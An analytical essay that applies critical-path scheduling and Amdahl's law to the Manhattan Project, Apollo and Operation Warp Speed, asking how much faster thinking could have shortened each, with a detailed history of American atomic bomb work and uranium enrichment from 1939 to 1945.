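# Crash programs where design outpaced production and testing: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

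## How to tell which part of a program faster thinking could shorten

A crash program is an effort that spends heavily and runs steps in parallel to finish as early as possible. The best-known American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed, which backed the first COVID-19 vaccines. In popular accounts of all three, a few clever people worked out the design early, and then everyone waited for factories, test stands or clinical trials.

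The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, initially for fear that Germany would get one first. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) dates the project's formal start to August 1942 and the first four bombs to about three years later, two of which the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944.

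In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. NASA, the US space agency, spent about $25 billion on the Apollo program at the prices of the time. At the peak, some 400,000 people worked on it, most of them for contractors.

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The program committed more than $10 billion and aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021. The two leading vaccines each went through a trial with at least 30,000 volunteers. In December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, the US regulator granted the first emergency use authorization for a COVID-19 vaccine, which allowed its use before full approval.

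Suppose the people on these programs had thought just as well but several times faster, while concrete set, rockets flew and patients fell ill at the same pace as before. The popular account implies that the programs would have finished hardly any sooner. One can check this by examining their schedules one stretch at a time.

### Three kinds of time

Thought-bound time is spent calculating, designing, writing or analyzing. World-bound time is spent building, producing, transporting, testing or observing. Decision time is the time committees, governments or regulators take to decide.

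A program's staff cannot make a regulator's decisions, however fast they think, so decision time should be counted separately from thinking time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. It divides biomedical research into nine tasks, classifies only the running of experiments as physical, and counts ethics approval and permits as cognitive. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) draws a better distinction for this purpose. It argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, or authority, which has to come from an institution.

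### The critical path

Because some jobs run in parallel, a project's earliest possible finishing date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, rather than on the total duration of all its jobs. Kelley and Walker described how to find this path in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). They developed the method for DuPont, the chemical company that had earlier been the prime contractor for the Manhattan Project's plutonium works. A planner lists the jobs, how long each takes, and which must come before which. The planner then works forward from the start to find the earliest date each job can begin, and backward from the finish to find the latest date each can end without delaying the project. If the time between those two dates equals the job's duration, the job is critical, and any delay in it delays the whole project.

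Other jobs have slack. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for the US Congress, defines slack as the time a job can slip before it delays the finishing date. Shortening a job that has slack therefore does not make the program finish sooner.

In the original method, Kelley and Walker treated the delivery of materials, plans and even the authorization of funds as separate jobs, so the diagram includes decision time. They also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take however much money was spent. A crash program pushes its critical jobs toward that limit, so the world-bound time in its record often already excludes much of what could easily be saved.

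Crash programs also rely on concurrency, which means starting a later step, such as building a factory, before the earlier step it depends on is finished. In a report on the F-22 fighter, GAO (1995) defined the term more narrowly, as overlap between a system's development and its production, and said the usual reason for it was to get the system into service sooner. Concurrency takes thinking off the critical path by letting it continue during construction. It also makes late discoveries expensive, since correcting a design mistake may mean tearing out something already built. In the critical-path method, each job must be finished before its successor begins, so an analyst has to split overlapping work into smaller jobs that meet this condition.

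### The formula and its ceiling

Let D be the thought-bound time on the critical path, and W everything else on it, world-bound and decision time together. The program takes D + W. If people think k times faster, it takes

D/k + W.

If thinking takes time D, the rest of the schedule takes time W, and thinking becomes k times faster, the saving is D × (1 − 1/k). Even infinitely fast thinking leaves W unchanged, so the saving can't exceed D, which is D/(D + W) of the original schedule.

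This is a form of Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument about the limits of using many processors at once in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967). *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to chip design. If producing candidate designs takes a fifth of a project's time, a tool that produces them twenty times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool makes it 1.25 times as fast. Wang assumed the one-fifth share rather than measuring it, but the arithmetic holds for any project whose steps follow one another. Doubling the speed of thinking saves half the time that faster thinking could ever save, and a tenfold increase saves nine tenths. Whether k is ten or a hundred therefore matters much less than the size of D.

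The k in the formula is a speed, and hiring more people does not raise it in proportion. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late project adds communication among them faster than it adds work. The three crash programs could hire as many people as they could find, but they could not hire staff who did a month's thinking in three days.

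### A worked example

Real programs have branches. An invented example has two, and both must finish before the program can. Branch A is a large plant with a simple design, and branch B is a smaller device with a difficult design. The two run in parallel from the start.

| | Thought (months) | Building (months) | Total | Total with thinking ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 2 | 34 | 36 | 34.2 |
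| Branch B | 12 | 18 | 30 | 19.2 |

The program initially takes 36 months because it has to wait for A, while B has six months of slack. With thinking ten times faster, B finishes almost eleven months earlier, but the program still has to wait for A. It now takes 34.2 months, a cut of 5%.

Thinking took up 14 of the 66 months of work in the two branches, or 21%. Putting that share into the formula gives a predicted cut of 19%, nearly four times the true figure. Wang warns against this error. Adding up the running times of separate tasks does not give elapsed time, and a faster designer may save nothing if the design would have had to wait anyway for a review or a slot on a machine. Estimating the cut requires the dates of the tasks and the dependencies between them.

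The critical path can also switch branches after a speed-up. Suppose B's design is harder than the table assumes and takes 20 months. B then needs 38 months and sets the finishing date, and more than half of its time is thinking. Tenfold faster thinking would cut B to 20 months, a saving of 18, but the program would save only 3.8 months because A would still take 34.2. A becomes the critical path once people think an eighth faster than before, and further speed then shortens the program only by shortening A's two months of design. With several branches, the finishing date is the largest value of D/k + W among them, so the ceiling calculated from the original critical path may be far too high.

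### Thinking faster, choosing better, deciding sooner

The formula covers only the time saved when the same people reach the same conclusions faster. People who argue about crash programs often move from this to a different claim, that cleverer people would have picked a better route. A better route can shorten W itself, and the ceiling does not apply to that saving. In the table above, a plant design that cut A's building time from 34 months to 28 would bring the finish forward by six months, more than three times what thinking ten times faster saved.

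*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), collects several cases where faster thinking could have shortened the work. In one, wartime teams in the United States and the Soviet Union failed to get centrifuges to work for enrichment, the process of raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 in uranium. They settled too quickly on a basic design and then only tinkered with it. Small teams succeeded after the war using existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuge turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as the other methods.

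Faster thinkers might sometimes have chosen better. With ten times as many hours of thought, people could have re-examined the centrifuge's main elements while the other plants were being built. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a similar counterpoint to Amdahl, Gustafson's law, in which extra capacity is used to do more in the same time instead of the same amount in less. But many bad choices were not caused by a shortage of thinking time. British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly, possibly because their samples were impure, and rejected it as a reactor material. If they had thought faster but used the same samples, they would have reached the same wrong answer sooner. Faster cognition here means thinking of the same quality at a higher speed, so better choices are a separate hypothetical and are left out of D.

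A decision can also be delayed for reasons that faster calculation would not fix. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, received a British report on the feasibility of a bomb and filed it away without showing it to the committee's scientists. They could not have shortened that delay by calculating faster, because they needed someone to show them the report.

### When the clock starts

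How much of a program consists of thinking depends heavily on when the count starts. Ord notes that some writers use "Manhattan Project" for the whole American effort, which took six and a half years from the discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, to a working bomb, while others mean only the final three years. Ord divides the longer span into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. Counting from the discovery of fission instead of from 1942 brings in most of the basic physics and the government's hesitation, but it would be wrong to say that the added years were limited by the speed of thinking. Popp and colleagues argue that a well-organized and well-funded program could quite conceivably have done the groundwork of those first three years in much less time, which suggests that a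 good part of the time was spent on something other than thinking.

In the invented program, faster thinking could save at most 2 months in 36, or 6%. If a 24-month preliminary period comes first, with ten of those months thought-bound and on the critical path, the maximum saving rises to 12 months in 60, or 20%, even though the program itself is unchanged.

Apollo and Operation Warp Speed have the same problem. American engineers were working on large rocket engines before Kennedy's speech, and the two-day design of a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020 drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA. A late starting date is fair for estimating what a government could have gained once it had committed itself, but it understates how long the technology took to invent. A figure for "the share that was thought" therefore means little unless the reader knows which period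 it covers.

### Why budgets and head counts mislead

Money is a poor basis for estimating D, even though accounts survive better than diaries. Ord explains why by splitting the requirements for a bomb into "insight" and "grind". Insight is the capacity of very talented people to make sudden progress, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that large sums of money or lower-skilled labor can produce. Ord acknowledges a continuum between the two.

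All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project, theoretical and practical, made up only 8% of its cost. Ord argues that this figure understates how hard the insight was to get. Scientists cost little to employ but were very scarce, other war work such as radar competed for them, and no country could have found many more of the best ones before the war ended. The work's share of the cost was therefore a poor guide to how much the program depended on it.

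A group's share of the labor can differ greatly from its share of the schedule. Suppose that in branch A twenty designers work for two months and then 10,000 builders work for 34. The designers supply about one hundredth of one percent of the labor but take up almost 6% of the schedule. On the other hand, a large and expensive scientific staff may spend two years on problems that all have slack, in which case its share of the critical path is zero.

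Ord's distinction between insight and grind concerns what a program needs to succeed at all, and it also differs from the distinction between thought-bound and world-bound time. Months of arithmetic done by a roomful of clerks are grind, but faster thinking would shorten them. An insight may have to wait for an experiment that faster thinking would not speed up. The length of a schedule has to be worked out from dates.

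### The rule for counting

A tally of a program begins at a stated date and follows the critical path to the finish, classifying each stretch as thought-bound, world-bound, decision or mixed. Regardless of its quality, thinking done in parallel with a longer task is not counted.

Some work will inevitably fall into the mixed class. Engineers fire an engine, study the wreckage, change a part and fire again, and the surviving record may give only the dates when the problem began and ended. The lower bound counts none of that time as thought-bound, and the upper bound counts all of it. Records of how long each test took narrow the range.

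If a critical path of 36 months consists of 2 months of thought, 24 of building and testing, 4 of decision and 6 of mixed work, thinking ten times faster would save between 1.8 and 7.2 months, or 5% to 20% of the schedule, depending on how much of the mixed work is thought. The next-longest branch may also limit the saving. If that branch were 33 months of pure construction, the program could save at most 3 months, however fast anyone thought.

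## The atomic bomb, 1939–1942: from the discovery of fission to the decision to build

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle from an atomic nucleus) splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions keeps growing in a chain reaction. Physicists hoped to hold such a reaction steady in a reactor, and they soon saw that an uncontrolled one might make a bomb.

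The US government set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, about 43 months after American physicists learned of fission. Physicists spent very little of that time coming up with the main ideas.

### How quickly the ideas came

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Ord recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility independently within about a week of the news of fission. Physicists still had to check that fission releases neutrons. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he needed a block of beryllium from England and a gram of radium, which he rented with a borrowed $2,000. Once he had both, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University, on 3 March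 1939.

The reactor took a little longer. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones do, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard and Fermi spent the spring testing water and believed it would work, until the physicist George Placzek showed them that it would not. In early July, Szilard's simple calculations suggested that graphite would work much better, and within days he had also found the best layout, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the graphite.

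The official American account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains why the lattice helps. Uranium tends to absorb neutrons of certain intermediate speeds without splitting. In a uniform mixture, a neutron loses little energy between encounters with uranium, so it will probably meet some at one of those speeds. When the uranium is in widely spaced lumps, the neutron loses much more energy between encounters.

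A bomb needs fast neutrons, because a reaction that relied on slow ones would blow the uranium apart before much of it had split. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked this out in March 1940. They estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote their memorandum to the British government in a few days.

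American physicists took far longer to reach the same point. As late as May 1941, according to Popp and colleagues, an American review committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons. Szilard blamed the secrecy rules for the delay. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, he wrote that from the autumn of 1940 the rules had kept the Columbia group studying fission from talking properly to the group studying enrichment. Together the two groups had the measurements, but they failed to see that a small bomb was possible.

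The rules can explain only part of the delay, because they came half a year after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and American physicists had been free to talk before then. Two Americans had even sat in on British meetings about the bomb. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) gives a simpler reason: physicists in the American program concentrated on slow neutrons because they saw little purpose in designing a weapon before they knew how to make the material for one.

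### What they had to measure

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum gave a critical mass of 0.6 kg, but the true figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kg. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, Mark Chadwick (2021) traces the error to the fission cross section, which expresses how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus as a target area, measured in barns. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns for fission by fast neutrons, apparently influenced by a Paris measurement of a different quantity. The best modern value is about 1.2 barns.

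The formula that the bomb designers were using by 1943 shows why this mattered so much. Apart from a correction factor, the critical mass M follows

M ∝ 1 / (ρ² × [σF × σT × (ν − 1)]^1.5),

where ρ is the density of the metal, σF the fission cross section, σT the transport cross section (which describes how collisions of all kinds hinder a neutron's escape), and ν the number of neutrons per fission. Halving σF raises the critical mass almost threefold, and the correction factor raises it further.

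Published data were not good enough to settle the critical mass. In 1939 the American physicist Merle Tuve published measurements that implied a fission cross section of about 0.4 barns. Using that figure in the formula, with modern values for everything else, gives a critical mass of more than 500 kg. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, saw that 10 barns was far too high and guessed that Tuve's figure was too low. To find out, he and Frisch made measurements at the Liverpool cyclotron, a particle accelerator, in 1940 and 1941.

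Those results went into the report of the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up to study the bomb. In the summer of 1941 the committee estimated that the critical mass was most likely 9 kg, or 43 kg under pessimistic assumptions. The pessimistic case used a fission cross section of 1.5 barns instead of 2, 2.5 neutrons per fission instead of 3, and a transport cross section of 3.5 barns instead of 5. After more than a year of work, modest uncertainty in three measured numbers still left an almost fivefold uncertainty in the critical mass. In November, Compton's committee reported a range of 2 to 100 kg.

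Theorists in several countries suggested in 1940 that plutonium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, would work in a bomb. It also had to be made before anyone could be sure. A group at Berkeley started looking for it that summer. By late March 1941 the group had made 0.3 micrograms of the right isotope, plutonium-239, in a cyclotron, and by late May tests had shown that slow neutrons split it more readily than they split uranium-235.

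The first working reactor depended on materials even more. In October 1939 Szilard sent Briggs's uranium committee a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, estimating that a test would take about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. He added that nobody could yet predict the result with any confidence. By the time Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, he had more than 350 tonnes of graphite, 36 tonnes of oxide and 5.6 tonnes of uranium metal, according to Popp and colleagues. Industry had never made such quantities at the purity he needed. Szilard wrote that the reactor was running within two days of the pure materials becoming available.

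Nevertheless, some of the wait for materials was spent waiting for decisions. For much of 1942 Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had no authority to order his own supplies. Szilard thought this had nearly wrecked the project. He believed it was saved by luck, including Compton's friendship with the family that owned a chemical company.

### Waiting for the government

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter Leo Szilard had drafted to President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium. Roosevelt heard of it in October and appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, which promised $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. The money had still not arrived in February 1940. According to Szilard's memoir *America 1938 through November 1940*, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a uranium chain reaction between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

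Work then halted again for about six months. The committee had set up a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, but Briggs dissolved it at its first meeting. He feared that Congress would investigate if the government spent heavily on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens and the reaction then failed. Columbia finally got a $40,000 contract, under which Szilard went on the payroll in November 1940.

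Briggs had some grounds for caution, since Szilard had said that the outcome was uncertain. But reducing the uncertainty would have taken very little money. Ord puts American spending at $15 million for the three years of minor commitment and $1.8 billion for the next three.

The MAUD report changed the American government's view. It described a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. Briggs filed his copy away, but this probably caused less delay than the story suggests. Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner* notes that Bush and his deputy James Conant received a draft by another route in July 1941, only days after a disappointing American review. Briggs's own scientists heard of the findings weeks or months later, when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, visited the United States and told them.

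Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without that British push. The Briggs committee had concluded by early 1941 that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. On Wellerstein's view, the decision to build could easily have come later.

Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that secrecy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He argued that the Americans should have known by the autumn of 1940 what the British told them in mid-1941. He guessed that the first bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944.

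Szilard had quarreled with the project's managers for years, and his figure is hard to reconstruct. The gap between the autumn of 1940 and the middle of 1941 is only about nine months. In his 1944 notes he adds four months lost on an unsuitable contractor and five on moving an experimental reactor to Tennessee, but both delays concern plutonium and came mostly after August 1942. His evidence therefore supports a loss of perhaps nine months before the decision to build.

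Some decisions came quickly once Bush took charge. According to Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*, Bush told Roosevelt on 9 March 1942 that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". In May the program's leaders could not tell which method of making bomb material was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them at once. This was expensive, but it meant they did not have to wait to find out which method was best.

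At a conference in Berkeley that summer, theorists presented new calculations suggesting that a bomb would need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had indicated. Lewis writes that the participants still regarded the basic bomb as settled after two days. That summer the government committed itself to building the bomb, several months before Fermi's reactor ran.

### Would faster thinkers have avoided the German and Soviet mistakes?

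Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940. But they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. They correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the physicists then found the lattice almost immediately.

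The Soviet physicists had every measurement that Szilard had in July 1939. Faster thinking would have given them more time to reconsider, but they needed so little time once they had a reason to look again that they seem to have lacked a reason rather than time.

Accounts differ on whether the German measurement of graphite was wrong. Ord treats it as an error. Popp and colleagues, citing recent research, say that Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured their graphite correctly and that German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. If so, heavy water, though rarer, was the right choice of moderator given the graphite the Germans had. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had already worried about impurities such as boron. Faster thinking might have led the Germans to ask for purer graphite sooner, but a manufacturer would still have had to produce it.

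The German researchers also arranged most of their reactor experiments in layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945. Quicker experimenters might have tried one earlier, but German industry made only about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single loading of the small American reactor at Oak Ridge took 100 tonnes.

The more serious German gap was in the theory of the bomb. Heisenberg gave a nuclear explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and nobody in the project produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. German scientists had time to write one, since they published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, but nobody had asked them to and none volunteered.

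### How much time could the Americans have saved?

News of fission led to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum in Britain, then to the British MAUD report, and then to the decision in Washington to build a bomb. The table omits American reactor work because it went on in parallel and did not delay that decision. The ranges are rough estimates, and a month that could belong to more than one class counts toward the upper figure for each.

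| Stretch | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | 14 | 1–11 | 0–10 | 3 |
| March 1940 to the MAUD report, July 1941 | 16 | 1–3 | 0 | 13–15 |
| July 1941 to the Manhattan Project, August 1942 | 13 | 0–4 | 9–13 | 0–4 |
| Total | 43 | 2–18 | 9–23 | 16–22 |

The first three months went largely to experiments that counted the neutrons from fission. In the second stretch, the one to three months for analysis and writing are an assumption. In the third, four months of 1942 count as mixed work because calculations, experiments and committee work overlapped.

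Thinking ten times faster would have brought the decision forward by 2 to 16 months, or 4% to 38% of the period. Deciding ten times faster would have saved 8 to 21 months, or 19% to 48%. These savings overlap, so they cannot be added together. Doing both would have saved about 19 to 24 months.

Most of the uncertainty about how much time faster thinking could have saved comes from the ten months between the spring of 1939 and March 1940, when nobody worked out how a fast-neutron bomb would behave. Faster thinkers might have thought of the question earlier. But Frisch and Peierls needed only days once they took it up, and a government that had commissioned the study in the spring of 1939 could probably have had it by the summer. If those ten months were lost to a failure to ask the question rather than to slow thinking, faster thinking could have saved at most about seven months.

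Popp and colleagues are therefore probably right that the groundwork did not need three years. They cite the speed of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum as evidence, but its estimate of the critical mass was more than seventy times too small, and correcting it required measurements. An earlier American commitment could have shortened that work too, since nine of the fourteen cyclotrons running in the world in 1939 were in the United States and only two were in England.

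## The uranium bomb, 1942–1945: a design that waited for enriched uranium

In the spring of 1943 the Manhattan Project opened a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design its bombs. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, with an explosive charge that would fire one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another. Together they would exceed the critical mass. Ord rates this as easy to design compared with the rest of the bomb program. The hard part was getting the uranium-235. According to Popp and colleagues, a single uranium bomb took two thirds of the project's money and labor.

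### Why enrichment is slow

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate the two by their difference in weight, which is only a little over 1%. Most methods therefore enrich the uranium very slightly at each step, and a plant has to repeat the step hundreds or thousands of times. Much of the work comes at the start, when the plant must handle a great deal of uranium-238 to collect a little uranium-235. Popp and colleagues note that raising the share from 0.7% to 3% takes a third of all the separation work.

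To get enough enriched uranium during the war, the Army built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Oak Ridge took about 60% of the project's budget, or roughly $1.2 billion. Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, took about 20%, Los Alamos about 4%, and research elsewhere another 4%. Oak Ridge's two main plants each cost about a quarter of the whole budget. Ord calculates that 89% of the money for the larger one went on building it rather than running it.

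Many of the 125,000 people on the project at its peak worked in construction. The contractor for one Oak Ridge plant interviewed some 400,000 applicants. Measured by spending and headcount, the uranium bomb was mostly a construction project and only a small part science, though some of the construction had to wait for ideas.

### Y-12: breaking ground before settling the design

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project. Groves wanted to know by the end of the year which methods would produce a bomb soonest. On 12 November the committee that supervised the project decided to build full-scale plants for two enrichment methods, skipping the pilot plants in which engineers normally find the faults of a new process. Roosevelt approved the plans on 28 December. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official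 history, records that Bush told the president to expect bombs in the first half of 1945 and probably no earlier.

The Y-12 plant used the electromagnetic method, which sends charged uranium particles through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter particles more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed the method from an existing laboratory instrument. In January 1943 Groves astonished the contractors by demanding that the first production unit run by July.

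Builders broke ground on 18 February 1943, a month before the designers settled the main features of the plant. Soon the draftsmen could not produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with construction. Faster design work would have helped, though Gosling considers shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment the most serious threat to the deadline. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed thousands of tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets.

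The first production unit started up in November 1943 and ran badly. Tanks leaked and shifted under the pull of the magnets, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut the unit down and sent the coils back to their manufacturer. The second unit started in January and did little better. By the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium. The first four units did not run together until April, four months late, and the equipment for the second stage of enrichment needed a complete redesign.

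Gosling attributes these troubles to the decision to skip the pilot plant. A pilot plant would have exposed many of the faults earlier, but building and running one would also have taken months, so skipping it may still have saved time. The engineers found most of the faults only by switching the machines on, and then had to wait for repairs, though a careful reviewer might have worried about dirty oil in advance.

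In July 1943 Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. If he had had the higher estimate in January, he could have ordered the larger plant half a year sooner. Faster calculation might have saved some of that time, but the estimate also depended on measurements that physicists were still making.

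### K-25: a factory without its main component

K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Its pumps pushed a uranium gas against porous metal barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often, and the finished plant repeated this in 2,892 stages. Each barrier needed millions of microscopic holes and had to withstand pressure and a very corrosive gas without clogging. When Roosevelt approved the plant, nobody knew how to make such a barrier.

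The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* reports that the designers had a general layout by March 1943 but could not finish the design without a barrier, and work languished. Builders started on the power station at the end of May, partly because generators took so long to obtain and partly because the government could sell it if the enrichment process failed. They did not break ground for the process buildings until September. By then Groves had reduced K-25's role to enriching uranium part of the way, and Y-12 would complete the enrichment.

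Several groups worked on the barrier. Columbia University's laboratory favored a design based on a fine metal mesh that Edward Norris, an interior decorator, had made for a paint sprayer, but the barrier was brittle. Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories and at Bakelite, a plastics company, tried a different approach but didn't produce anything usable either. Then Clarence Johnson, who worked for the engineering company designing K-25, realized that treatments Columbia had developed for its barrier would also improve Bakelite's.

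Johnson's barrier was better than either, though still not good enough. In October 1943 the head of the design company proposed switching to it. Harold Urey, who ran the Columbia laboratory, objected that the switch would destroy his staff's morale. Groves kept both designs going in November and chose Johnson's in January 1944. Only 5% of the first samples from its pilot plant were acceptable. By April 45% were, but a full solution did not look close until late in the year. Popp and colleagues date the first process gas in K-25 to January 1945.

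Making the barrier was a problem of invention, although the project's accounts treat it as part of production. Johnson combined two things that others already knew, and people who thought faster, or who talked more freely with people at other companies, might have combined them months earlier. Groves then took almost three months to choose between the designs. Making, testing and rejecting batches, and adjusting the process, took most of the next year. Faster thinkers could have interpreted the results from each batch more quickly, but they would still have had to wait for the next one.

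The first section of K-25 was ready for testing in April 1944, nine months before the plant received its first gas. With a good barrier that spring, the finished sections could have sent slightly enriched uranium to Y-12 much sooner. The full plant would still have taken longer, because builders were still putting up most of it. In August 1943 the design company had already scheduled the plant's first substantial enrichment for June 1945, and its revised schedule a year later moved that date by only nine days.

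### S-50 and the winter of 1944–45

By the summer of 1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, Y-12 was performing poorly and K-25 still lacked barriers. Groves added a third plant, S-50, which used thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope gathers near the heat source in a tall column. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed the method outside the Manhattan Project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer had pointed out that it could supply Y-12 with slightly enriched uranium.

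Groves approved the S-50 plant on 24 June, and its first section started twelve weeks later, on 16 September. The contractor was able to build quickly because the plant was 21 copies of a section Abelson had already designed and built, and it used steam from K-25's power station. Leaking pipes then delayed full operation until March 1945, so construction and repairs took nearly nine months even though almost no design work remained.

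Over the winter the three plants began to work together. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through* credits better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12, as well as Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who coordinated a complicated schedule for passing uranium between plants. From March 1945 uranium went through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that all three plants were needed to supply the only uranium bomb of the war.

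### How long the gun waited

Los Alamos froze the gun design in February 1945. Popp and colleagues estimate that Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kg of enriched uranium by mid-August, enough for one bomb. The United States dropped that bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, so the last of its uranium must have reached Los Alamos by about the end of July. The finished design therefore waited about five months for uranium, out of a 35-month schedule, far less than the popular account implies.

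The designers had little reason to finish sooner. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that Los Alamos also hoped to use a gun for plutonium until July 1944, when measurements ruled it out. Oppenheimer then gave "all possible priority" to implosion, the alternative for plutonium, but asked his staff to complete all essential work on the uranium gun. In August 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff to expect bombs by 1 August 1945. The gun's designers could see that they had about a year, and their colleagues on implosion needed help more urgently.

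If uranium for a bomb had been on its way in the summer of 1944, Los Alamos would probably have put more people on the gun and finished it much earlier. But some of the work required enriched uranium. Carr writes that experiments on critical mass confirmed that the design was reliable, and Oak Ridge was not sending enough uranium for Los Alamos's experiments until the winter of 1944–45. The gun's designers were thus waiting for Oak Ridge even before February, and earlier deliveries would have sped up their work.

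So the slack was probably longer than five months, though its length cannot be determined from the date the design was frozen. Faster design work at Los Alamos would have lengthened the wait for uranium without making the uranium bomb ready any sooner.

### Joining the plants earlier

Project leaders were considering running the enrichment methods in series by 1943, earlier than Ord suggests. Ord writes that the project realized only very late in the war that each method worked best over a different range of enrichment, and that running them in series would be far more efficient. In early 1943, a review found that thermal diffusion could not produce bomb-grade uranium before 1946. Eger Murphree, an engineer on the project's executive committee, suggested using it for the first part of the enrichment instead, but the committee decided against it. Murphree's suggestion came more than a year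 before Oppenheimer's. In the summer of 1943, Groves decided that K-25 should feed Y-12.

Groves later wrote that if he had appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant. But S-50 used steam from K-25's power station, which did not fire its first boiler until April 1944, so an earlier plant would have needed its own steam. Y-12 also could not have used better feed before early 1944, because it was barely running.

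Oppenheimer thought that thermal diffusion could raise Y-12's output by 30% to 40%, though the engineers who checked his figures found them optimistic. If Y-12 had needed a year of steady production to make enough for a bomb, a gain of that size would have saved about three months. But production was rising steeply, with Oak Ridge making 70 kg up to mid-August 1945 and another 165 kg in the remaining four and a half months of the year. If output was doubling every two months, the same gain would have saved slightly less than one month. An earlier S-50 would have brought the bomb forward by perhaps one to three months, probably closer to one. The actual plant was finished late and leaked, and it saved an estimated week.

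### Keeping the centrifuge

A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules collect toward the outside and the lighter ones nearer the middle. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had separated chlorine isotopes this way by the late 1930s. In November 1941 an American review committee thought the method practical and further advanced than gaseous diffusion, but a year later the project gave it up as a production method.

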